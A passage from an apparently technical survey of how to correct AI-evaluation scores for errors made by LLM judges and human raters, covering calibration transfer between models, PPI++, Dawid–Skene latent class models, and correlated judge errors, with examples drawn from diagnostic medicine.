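Johnson and colleagues then analysed real data on 8,123 American women who had reported their height and weight before staff measured them. The odds ratio between measured obesity and diabetes was 6.06, and self-reported obesity gave 5.53. Five published studies suggested that self-reported obesity had a sensitivity of about 0.90 and a specificity of about 0.97. Johnson and colleagues corrected the odds ratio under four assumptions about how these rates differed between women with and without diabetes, and the median corrected odds ratios ranged from 6.39 to 9.37. All four were too high, and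 three were further from 6.06 than the uncorrected 5.53 was.

The correction fails because it applies the same rates to all women, although the form detected 92% of obese women with diabetes and only 83% of obese women without it. More accurate overall rates would not have solved the problem. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 gives an odds ratio of about 7.5, while the actual rates for all 8,123 women together, 0.84 and 0.98, give about 9.3.

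Obesity here is defined by splitting BMI, a continuous measure, at 30, so identical noise in both groups could have produced this difference, as in the four-level example. Women with diabetes may also know their weight better because doctors weigh them more often. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The correction that came closest, at 6.39, assumed that women with diabetes reported more accurately. When Johnson and colleagues kept that assumption and took the rates from each of the five studies in turn, the results ranged from 6.15 to 7.11, and every interval contained 6.06. The pattern of errors therefore mattered more than the choice of study. But none of the five studies gave separate rates for women with diabetes, so an investigator without the measurements would have had no evidence for choosing this assumption.

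*Good Practices for Observational Studies of Maternal Weight and Weight Gain* recommends measuring the errors in the study's own population, citing a large validation study in which the error in self-reported weight varied with the outcome. When researchers can't measure the errors, Johnson and colleagues advise reporting a range of results under several assumptions. In their data, no interval included an odds ratio of 1, so misreported weight was unlikely to explain the whole association.

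### One model's error rates applied to another

Fiedler tested the equivalent practice in AI evaluation with two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning without the option it chose and marked whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the answer key as the ground truth. A third of the questions formed the calibration set. For shared calibration, Fiedler used only Qwen's answers, to simulate having labels for an older model (Qwen) but not for a new one (Gemma 3).

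The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points. PPI++ used answers from both models but the same total number of labels as shared calibration.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw lead | Shared calibration | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
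| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

In all eight rows, the estimate from shared calibration was further from the true lead than the raw lead was. In biology with Mistral Large, its 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so an evaluator would have confidently concluded that the better model was much worse.

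Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. By the formula, using Qwen's rates lowers Gemma's corrected score by about 46 points. Gemma's actual accuracy was 76.6%, but its corrected score was 24.4%.

Qwen's corrected score was also too low, at 57.7% instead of 71.8%, even though the error rates came from its own answers. Mistral Large passed about 5 points fewer of Qwen's test answers than the calibrated rates predicted, and the correction divided that gap by 0.38, which enlarged it to 14 points.

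The judges probably did worse here than they would with full access to the answers. A model can choose the right option after poor reasoning, and a judge that rejects the reasoning is then marked wrong. The size of the failure is therefore specific to this test, but the formula applies to any judge whose rates differ between models.

Fiedler proposes that, before trusting a shared correction, researchers check whether J is large enough for both models and whether the difference between their J values is small relative to its uncertainty. Both checks gave a clear warning in biology, where the difference in J with Mistral Large was 0.29, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.46.

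In mathematics, shared calibration gave Qwen a lead over Gemma whose interval excluded zero with either judge, although the two models were practically equal. The checks had looked acceptable. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. With Gemma 4 as the judge, it was 0.64 and 0.67. Both intervals for the difference in J included zero.

One reason is that the difference in J does not cause the bias. J adds sensitivity and specificity, while the formula for the remaining error subtracts the change in one from the change in the other. If a judge's sensitivity is five points higher for a new model and its specificity is five points lower, J is the same for both models, but the judge is more lenient towards the new one. At a J of 0.3, the new model's corrected score will be about 17 points too high.

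This happened on a small scale in mathematics with Gemma 4 as the judge. The judge's sensitivity was 4 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen and its specificity was 1 point higher, so the two J values differed by only 0.03. Both changes lowered Gemma 3's corrected score. The formula predicts an error of −4.9 points, and the actual error was −4.8. With Mistral Large, the difference in sensitivity was 6 points, with an interval from 2 to 10, so anyone comparing the two rates separately would have seen the problem. Fiedler recommends reporting both rates as well as J.

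PPI++ was closer to the truth than the raw lead in six of the eight rows. In the other two, the raw lead was right by luck. For example, Mistral Large scored both models at about 70% in law, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%, so the two errors cancelled.

In biology, PPI++ got the direction right but made Gemma's lead about three times too large. With Mistral Large, its interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true value. Because J is so low, PPI++ gives the judge's marks on Gemma's answers a weight of only about 0.08, so its estimate for Gemma is almost entirely the share of correct answers in the calibration set. That share was probably too high by chance. Doubling the number of labels helped little, and the estimate was still +14.2.

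Developers face the same problem when they update an agent, because they often have labels for the old version but not the new one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, using test results as the reference. Three judges read the agents' proposed fixes. The uncorrected difference between versions in the judges' scores was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases.

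The judges were more likely to pass failed fixes from stronger agents, even on the same problem. Li's measure of this tendency correlated at 0.82 with the number of problems the agent solved. On its own, this bias would have added an average of 6.8 points to the newer version's lead. But the judges were also weak, with a typical J of 0.19 to 0.38, which shrank the real improvements. The two errors partly cancelled in the raw scores, leaving an average bias of only 2.8 points, but the correction undid the shrinkage and magnified the bias.

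Some of the added error was ordinary noise. When Li simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction still increased the average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The correction also added less error when the judge was better. On the 87% of answers that Claude Opus 5.5 had judged before an outage, correcting with the old version's rates raised the average error from 3.5 points to 5.2.

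### Error rates that depend on how an agent works

A judge that doesn't know which agent it is grading can still have different error rates for different agents, because the agents work differently. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines error rates that depend on the trajectory, the record of what an agent did during a task. It cites an earlier analysis of web agents, in which one judge's sensitivity was 0.84 for the shortest third of trajectories and 0.18 for the longest third. Sensitivity fell from 0.88 to 0.36 for a second judge and from 0.88 to 0.48 for a third.

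Suppose the first judge grades two agents that each complete 60% of their tasks. Agent A's successes are 80% short and 20% long, while agent B's are 40% short and 60% long. The judge's average sensitivity is 0.71 for A and 0.44 for B. If its specificity is 0.9 for both, the raw scores are 46% and 31%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% for A, which is right, but 34% for B.

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can widen the gap between its sensitivity on short and long trajectories. With three independent verdicts per trajectory, sensitivity rises from 0.84 to 0.93 on short trajectories but falls from 0.18 to 0.09 on long ones, because a majority vote makes a judge more reliable only where it is already right more than half the time.

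The evaluator could instead correct short and long trajectories separately, but length may not be the real cause, since long trajectories could also involve harder tasks or more tool use. Ameur and colleagues do not claim that length itself causes the drop. In a simulation, they sorted trajectories into 48 groups by length, type of task and amount of tool use, and required at least five correct and five incorrect calibration examples per group. With 600 labels, qualifying groups held only 21% of the trajectories to be scored. That share rose to 80% with 4,800 labels, but the average error was still 7.7 points.

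An agent's habits can affect a judge's grades as much as the length of its work can. Li had four judges grade customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark that checks whether the agent left the customer database in the right state. On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71% of the time and GPT-4o 62%, but the judge GPT-6 Sol scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

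The written policy for these tasks forbids an agent from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and about seven times in each successful retail conversation. GPT-4o broke it in fewer than half of its successful retail conversations. GPT-6 Sol mentioned the rule in 32% of its reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations and in none of its reasons for rejecting GPT-4o's.

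Whether this counts as a judge error is debatable. Li had asked the judges whether the agent followed the policy, and the benchmark's check doesn't test for the rule. A company that cares about the rule might prefer GPT-6 Sol's verdict. But if the aim is to estimate how often agents complete the task, the verdicts are wrong, and error rates from GPT-4o's conversations cannot correct Claude's score. Across the judges and agents, correcting one agent's retail score with the other's error rates gave an average error of 46 points.

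### When the experts are wrong

Every correction described so far assumes that the calibration labels are correct. On a benchmark of web agents that Li also analysed, two experts labelled the same 84 trajectories and agreed on 89% of them. If the experts were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each would have been wrong about 6% of the time. Their error rate would be higher if they tended to make the same mistakes.

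*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) treats the human rater as another imperfect grader with its own sensitivity and specificity. The share of answers that people mark correct then follows the raw-score formula. Suppose experts pass 95% of correct answers and fail 90% of incorrect ones. A model with a true accuracy of 60% will score 61%, so the error hardly matters there. But a model with a true accuracy of 30% will score 35.5%, and one with 90% will score 86.5%.

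Calibrating a judge against these experts measures its agreement with them instead of its accuracy. The effect depends on whether the judge and the experts make the same mistakes. Take the judge with a true sensitivity of 0.9 and a true specificity of 0.7, and suppose the experts label answers from the model with a true accuracy of 60%. If their mistakes are independent of the judge's, the judge appears to have rates of 0.86 and 0.65. If every answer that fools the experts also fools the judge, it appears to have rates of 0.95 and 0.79. Using these rates to correct other models' scores gives:

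| True accuracy | Experts' score | Corrected, independent mistakes | Corrected, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% | 26% | 37% |
| 60% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 96% | 85% |

If the experts' mistakes are independent of the judge's, the judge looks less accurate than it is, and the correction exaggerates the differences between models. If the experts and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, the judge looks more accurate than it is, and the correction leaves the differences too small. The ordinary calibration table can't be used to tell these cases apart, because its reference labels are the experts' verdicts, which may themselves be wrong.

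An evaluator can correct the experts' labels too, using the Rogan–Gladen formula, if the experts' error rates have been measured with a more reliable process, such as a panel that resolves disagreements. Choi and colleagues show that this correction divides the variance by the square of the experts' J. With a J of 0.85, the evaluator needs about 1.4 times as many labels for the same precision, even if the experts' error rates are known exactly. If they are not, the uncertainty about them limits the precision, however many ordinary labels the evaluator collects.

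Automatic reference labels raise the same question. In Li's coding study, GPT-5.5 reviewed two sets of 175 fixes on which most judges had disagreed with the tests. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of the fixes that had failed them and 49% of those that had passed. Adjusting for these disagreements hardly changed the finding that judges are more lenient towards stronger agents' failures. However, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no engineer independently checked the fixes.

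### What the safeguards cost

Checking whether two models can share calibration requires labelled answers from both, which uses up much of the saving from sharing. The check can even need more labels than comparing the models directly. With the 0.9 and 0.7 judge and two models that are both about 60% accurate, showing that sharing adds no more than about 2 points of bias takes roughly 7,400 labels per model. Experts could measure the gap between the models directly with about 4,600 labels per model, for a margin of error of 2 points. Giving both models the same questions would lower both numbers. Fiedler points out that the same check can support later evaluations of the same models, but Li's results suggest that a new version needs a new check.

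As an alternative, Li recommends having experts label a random sample of the outputs under comparison, and so do Ameur and colleagues. Ameur and colleagues combine these labels with the judge's marks by augmented inverse-probability weighting, which builds corrected labels in the same way as design-based supervised learning. This method doesn't require equal error rates, but experts must correctly label a sample of each agent's work.

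Ameur and colleagues tested this on partly simulated data from four agents whose trajectories differed. Although the Rogan–Gladen correction used the exact average error rates for the calibration data, its error averaged 17 points and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With the random samples, bias was below 0.3 points. In their simulation with 48 groups, labelling a random 12% of each test gave an average error of about 2 points. A test of 10,000 tasks would therefore need 1,200 expert labels per agent. They have not yet tried the method on real agents with live judges.

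Evaluators may also want to check the results as labels arrive and stop when the answer looks clear. Ordinary 95% intervals are not designed for repeated checking. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated these intervals after each of 3,000 tasks, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 54% of runs. A confidence sequence, which is designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5% of runs but was wider.

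Once experts have labelled a random sample of the current outputs, the judge may add little. In Li's coding data, expert labels were simulated by revealing the test results for 80 problems. Those results alone gave an interval 14.9 points wide for the difference between two versions, and adding the judge's marks through PPI++ reduced it to 14.2. Two versions of an agent tend to solve the same problems, so only the few where they differ provide evidence about the gap, and weak judges help little with those.

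Choi and colleagues reached a similar result for single scores. They had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro and calculated whether a Rogan–Gladen correction could match the precision of direct human labelling with fewer human labels. It could for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and model, even with unlimited judge marks. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, it could for none. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers accurately, but using its marks would have required four times as many human labels as direct labelling.

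Sampling answers according to the model's stated confidence is a simpler way to reduce the number of labels needed. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Choi and colleagues sorted its answers into bands by stated confidence and sampled each band in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The stated confidence was poorly calibrated, but this doesn't bias the estimate because confidence only determines the bands. When each band got the same number of labels, the typical error rose to 4.6 points because most of the answers were in a few large bands.

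## Estimating grader errors without trusted labels

All the corrections so far need trusted labels. Doctors often have none, because for many diseases no test is always right, and people evaluating AI may have none either if experts are too expensive or can't settle the answer. But when several imperfect graders mark the same answers, their agreements and disagreements give some information about how often each grader is wrong. Statisticians use this information to estimate error rates with latent class models, where "latent" means that nobody observes the class (correct or incorrect) each answer belongs to.

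### Counting facts and unknowns

Two graders can produce four patterns of marks on an answer: both pass it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of answers with each pattern add up to 1, so only three of the shares are independent. The true accuracy and each grader's sensitivity and specificity make five unknowns. Infinitely many combinations of these values therefore fit the marks equally well, however many answers the graders mark.

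A third grader adds two unknowns but doubles the number of patterns to eight, which gives seven facts for seven unknowns. The count also balances if the same two graders mark answers from two populations with different true rates. In general, R graders and S populations give (2^R − 1) × S facts for 2R + S unknowns:

| Graders | Populations | Facts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
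| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

This count depends on conditional independence, which means that once we know whether an answer is correct, one grader's mark doesn't help us predict another's. The chance that two graders both pass a correct answer is then the product of their sensitivities. Without this assumption, each pattern of marks would need one probability among correct answers and another among incorrect ones. With three graders, there would be 15 unknowns but only seven facts.

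Independence also explains how graders can check one another. If their mistakes are unrelated, two graders can agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth, and the covariance of their marks is

θ(1 − θ) × J1 × J2

With three graders, the three covariances show which grader follows the truth most closely, because a grader with a low J agrees less with both others. The other four facts are the three pass rates and the share of answers that all three graders pass.

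### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved the case with six facts and six unknowns. Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium:

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
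| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Hardly anyone in the school district had tuberculosis, so when the two tests disagreed, the positive result was usually wrong. Most people in the sanatorium did have it, so there the negative result was usually wrong. Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. They estimated false-positive rates of 0.7% for the Mantoux test and 1.6% for the Tine test, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, respectively. Among 362 sanatorium patients whose disease a bacterial culture had confirmed, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test missed 3.3%.

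This was an unusually easy case because the populations differed so much that treating the Mantoux test as perfect gave nearly the same error rates for the Tine test. The culture results checked only the missed cases, not the false positives. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But both their tests looked for a hard swelling on the arm, so anything other than tuberculosis that made the skin react could have produced false positives on both.

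The method also requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations. Suppose an evaluator uses two judges on an easy benchmark, where a model's true accuracy is 80%, and a hard one, where it is 40%. Both judges have a sensitivity of 0.9 on both benchmarks, but their specificity is 0.7 on the easy one and 0.6 on the hard one. The method estimates accuracies of 69% and 34%, and a specificity of 0.58 for both judges, which is lower than either actual value. Because the method fits six unknowns to six observed quantities, it can match the data exactly even when the error rates differ, so the evaluator gets no warning.

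Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, discusses Gastwirth and Sinclair's application of the method to 411 American trials for burglary and car theft in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. They treated the two crimes as the two populations, and estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges convicted none of the innocent. The standard error of the second figure was 40 percentage points, so it provides almost no evidence about judges. Spencer also doubts that error rates are constant, because some cases are harder than others. It is unclear whether the hidden class is the people who committed the crime or the people against whom there was enough evidence.

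### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The best-known method for three or more graders comes from medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers made mistakes about patients when nobody knew the true answer. For right-or-wrong marks, the algorithm works like this:

1. Guess which answers are correct, usually by majority vote.
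2. Treat the guess as the truth, and calculate the true accuracy and each grader's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, given its marks.
4. Replace the guess with these probabilities and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. An answer with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of an incorrect one.

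Suppose three judges mark 5,000 answers, of which 3,000 are correct. Judge A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and judge B has 0.8 for both. Judge C is lenient, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5. If their mistakes are independent, we expect the counts below. The last three columns show the estimated probability that an answer with those marks is correct.

| A | B | C | Answers | Majority vote | After one round | Final |
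|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | 1,964 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| pass | pass | fail | 236 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| pass | fail | pass | 566 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| fail | pass | pass | 396 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| pass | fail | fail | 134 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| fail | pass | fail | 204 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| fail | fail | pass | 774 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| fail | fail | fail | 726 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

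Majority voting puts the model's accuracy at 63.2%. Measured against the majority, A has a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.93, B has 0.82 and 0.89, and C has 0.93 and 0.58. B and C passed 396 answers that A failed. The probability that an answer is correct and gets these marks is 0.632 × 0.125 × 0.821 × 0.925 = 0.060, and the probability that it is incorrect and gets them is 0.368 × 0.927 × 0.111 × 0.421 = 0.016. An answer with these marks is therefore correct with probability 0.060 / (0.060 + 0.016) = 0.79.

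Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure, and after three rounds this probability has fallen only to 0.70. It ends at 0.55, because C's pass is weak evidence and A's fail is strong evidence. The procedure recovers the true accuracy of 60% and the rates that generated the table. It does this without trusted labels, but the result depends on the judges' mistakes being independent.

With only two graders, the algorithm still produces estimates, but many different estimates fit the marks equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm to combine labels from two language models, starting it from 400 human labels and adding a prior assumption that each model is more often right than wrong. Those additions determine which of the possible solutions the algorithm reaches.

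Even with enough graders, every solution has a mirror image that fits the data equally well. In the example, swapping the names "correct" and "incorrect" changes the accuracy to 40% and A's sensitivity and specificity to 0.1. To choose between the two solutions, Hui and Walter assume that the standard test has a positive J. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) instead chooses the one that agrees better with the majority of the judges, which is the wrong choice if the majority is usually mistaken.

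Majority voting needs more than a positive J, because it helps only where a judge is right more than half the time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models repeated marks from a single language model. One small model in the paper accepted 78.6% of wrong answers, but its J was still 0.09 because it accepted right answers slightly more often.

### How a shared mistake passes for the truth

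In a hypothetical example, three judges, each with the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 used earlier, mark 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct. Of the 400 incorrect answers, 100 repeat a popular misconception that all three judges share. Each judge passes 90% of these 100, the same rate as for correct answers, and 10% of the other 300. Each therefore passes 120 of the 400 incorrect answers, which matches its specificity of 0.7.

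The marks on the 100 misconceptions look exactly like the marks on correct answers. The algorithm therefore groups them together and finds 700 "correct" answers:

| | Truth | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The raw score was 66%, so the correction made the estimate worse and the judges appear more accurate. The model fits perfectly, and would do so even with 20 judges if they all shared the misconception.

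If only some judges share their mistakes, the algorithm underestimates the accuracy of the others. In the extreme case, two of the three judges always give identical marks, perhaps because they are the same model under two names. The algorithm then treats their marks as the truth and rates both as perfect. The third judge is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, but its estimated sensitivity falls to 0.79 and its estimated specificity to 0.59.

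Spencer builds on a result by Uebersax that explains why such estimates tend to flatter the graders. A latent class model looks for the division into two groups that best explains the marks, not for the division into true and false. If the graders are better than chance at telling the two groups apart, and the truth doesn't help predict their marks once the group is known, the estimated error rates can't be higher than the real ones. Spencer illustrates this with three hearing tests on 666 people whose hearing was also measured with a trusted test:

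| | False-positive rate, trusted test | False-positive rate, latent class model | False-negative rate, trusted test | False-negative rate, latent class model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 40.1% | 12.9% | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Test 2 | 36.0% | 13.3% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Test 3 | 53.7% | 31.2% | 24.9% | 10.2% |

The model also estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, when the trusted figure was 42%.

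Spencer's paper also describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three ways. According to university records, about a quarter of those who had received a D or F denied it when asked directly, and about a quarter did so when asked for their worst grade. A latent class model estimated these shares at 2% and 1%. Someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or wants to hide it, will probably answer both questions consistently, and the model treats consistent answers as accurate.

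### What happens with dependent medical tests

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 studies with four tests, two of which gave correlated results among sick people. They analysed each study as if all four tests were independent. The estimated sensitivity of the two dependent tests was typically 9 points too high, and in some studies nearly 40 points too high. The 95% intervals contained the true sensitivity only about 18% of the time, and only about 5% of the time in studies of 5,000 people.

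Four tests provide more data than the model needs to estimate its unknowns, so an analyst can use the excess to check whether the model fits. The checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the studies, but they were bad at locating it. A plot comparing the observed and predicted correlations identified the dependent pair of tests 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two 65% of the time.

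Okkaoglu and colleagues trace this to the way the model fits the data. In one setting, the dependent tests agreed on 87% of people and the independent tests on 82%. The model matched the 87% almost exactly by overestimating the accuracy of the dependent tests, but it predicted only 79% agreement for the independent tests. An analyst who relied on the plot would therefore allow for dependence between the wrong tests. The checks worked properly mainly when the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones.

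Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, also found that errors can be attributed to the wrong test. They simulated one bacterial culture test and four blood tests whose results were correlated among infected people. When the analysis ignored this correlation, the 95% interval for the culture test's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of simulated studies, even though the culture test was not one of the correlated tests.

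But the usual alternative, treating the culture test as perfect, was worse, because its intervals for the specificity of the blood tests never contained the true value. So a latent class model with a false assumption can be better than a bad gold standard, at least when one of the tests is truly independent.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer to each question was the majority view of 100 people.

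Kohli recorded each judge's errors as ones and correct answers as zeros, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between pairs of judges. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here that gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the average of the nine judges is as noisy as the average of about two independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the result can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

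All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The Dawid–Skene algorithm did slightly worse than majority voting on these questions (70.7%) and slightly better on another set (89.5% against 88.7%).

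Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, since Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people were divided. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, a benchmark where judges choose the better of two responses. The correlation also remained when Kohli looked separately at questions with the same true answer, where there should be none if conditional independence holds.

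Using judges from several developers is not a reliable remedy for correlation between them. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's study, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors were more correlated among stronger judges than among weaker ones. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of 400 response pairs correctly, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for how difficult the pairs were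 for the open models hardly changed the correlation among the frontier judges.

A higher effective number doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The formula measures how much averaging reduces noise, and three very accurate judges that make the same few mistakes can still outperform a more varied panel.

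Ignoring the correlation makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the ten judges significantly preferred the better responses. A test that counted all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant preference in 79% of the sets, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found it in 52%. In 28% of the sets, only the first test was significant. These extra findings were correct because the preferred responses really were better, but counting the votes as independent would also overstate the evidence for a difference that did not exist. The problem nearly vanished on other material, affecting at most 2% of the sets for mathematics.

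Judges built in different ways can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a classifier that gives each permitted answer a probability and writes no explanation. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Part of this may be due to the human labels, because all these judges gave lower marks than the human raters on most of the rating scales, and the raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

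### Models that allow for dependence

An analyst can add shared mistakes to the model, but each addition requires another assumption. One approach gives every patient a hidden trait, such as how severe the infection is, that makes all the related tests more or less likely to detect the infection. For AI answers, the trait could be how subtle a mistake is. Keddie and colleagues assumed that this trait follows a bell curve, affects all four blood tests equally, and doesn't affect the culture test.

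In Keddie and colleagues' simulations, where these assumptions were true, allowing for dependence among infected people raised the share of intervals that contained the culture test's true specificity from 8% to 97%. When there was no dependence, allowing for it reduced precision by less than 2%. The most general version, which allowed for dependence among both infected and uninfected people, sometimes failed to converge, and they discarded 3% to 13% of its runs.

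Real data show less clearly which version is right. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial disease, in 320 patients in Thailand. The independence model predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 69 did, so the model was probably wrong. The estimated sensitivity of the culture test was 61% under independence, 60% with dependence among infected patients, 74% with dependence among uninfected patients and 67% with both. The model with both kinds of dependence fitted best, but only narrowly. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, warn that with few tests, models with different kinds of dependence can fit about equally well but give different estimates of the error rates.

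*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) develops a model specifically for AI judges. The model has a separate term for how strongly each pair of judges' marks tend to go together. In its most general form, these terms can differ between correct and incorrect answers. Agreement between two judges that usually make the same mistakes then counts for less, whereas a method that assumes independence can assign a probability of almost 1 to the wrong label.

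Accounting for dependence between judges can provably make an extreme difference. Suppose each judge is no better than a coin toss, but the judges tend to agree with one another on one type of answer and not on the other. Their marks are useless to a method that assumes independence, while a method that uses the pattern of agreement becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. The proof assumes that the second method is given the true pattern of dependence, which an evaluator would have to estimate. With six real judges on three tasks, the model that accounts for dependence did better than majority voting and Dawid–Skene.

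The pair terms add unknowns to the model. If they are the same for correct and incorrect answers, four judges give 15 facts for 15 unknowns. If they can differ, four judges still give 15 facts, but there are 21 unknowns. It takes five judges for the two counts to match, at 31 each. Even then, the model assumes that three or more judges have no tendency to fail together beyond what the pair terms explain.

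None of these models can identify the 100 misconceptions in the earlier example. The independence model already fits the marks perfectly, so an analyst has no reason to add dependence, and nothing in the marks distinguishes a misconception that every judge accepts from a correct answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, which can reveal the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. They also used such a set to choose between majority voting and more complicated rules, and selected majority voting for all eight collections of factual claims they tested.

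An evaluator may have no trusted labels and no reason to believe that the graders' errors are independent. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that the Dawid–Skene method then cannot give a single estimate of the true share, and that outside limits on the graders' error rates can narrow it only to a range.

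## Bounds on the true score when error rates are known only roughly

The Dawid–Skene algorithm produces a single figure by assuming that the judges' mistakes are independent. Partial identification avoids assumptions of this kind but gives a range. The evaluator states only what they can defend about the judge, such as "it passes between 85% and 95% of correct answers", and reports every true accuracy compatible with that statement and the judge's marks. Some assumption is always needed in addition to the data (Manski, 2003, *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*).

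### From a limit on errors to a limit on the truth

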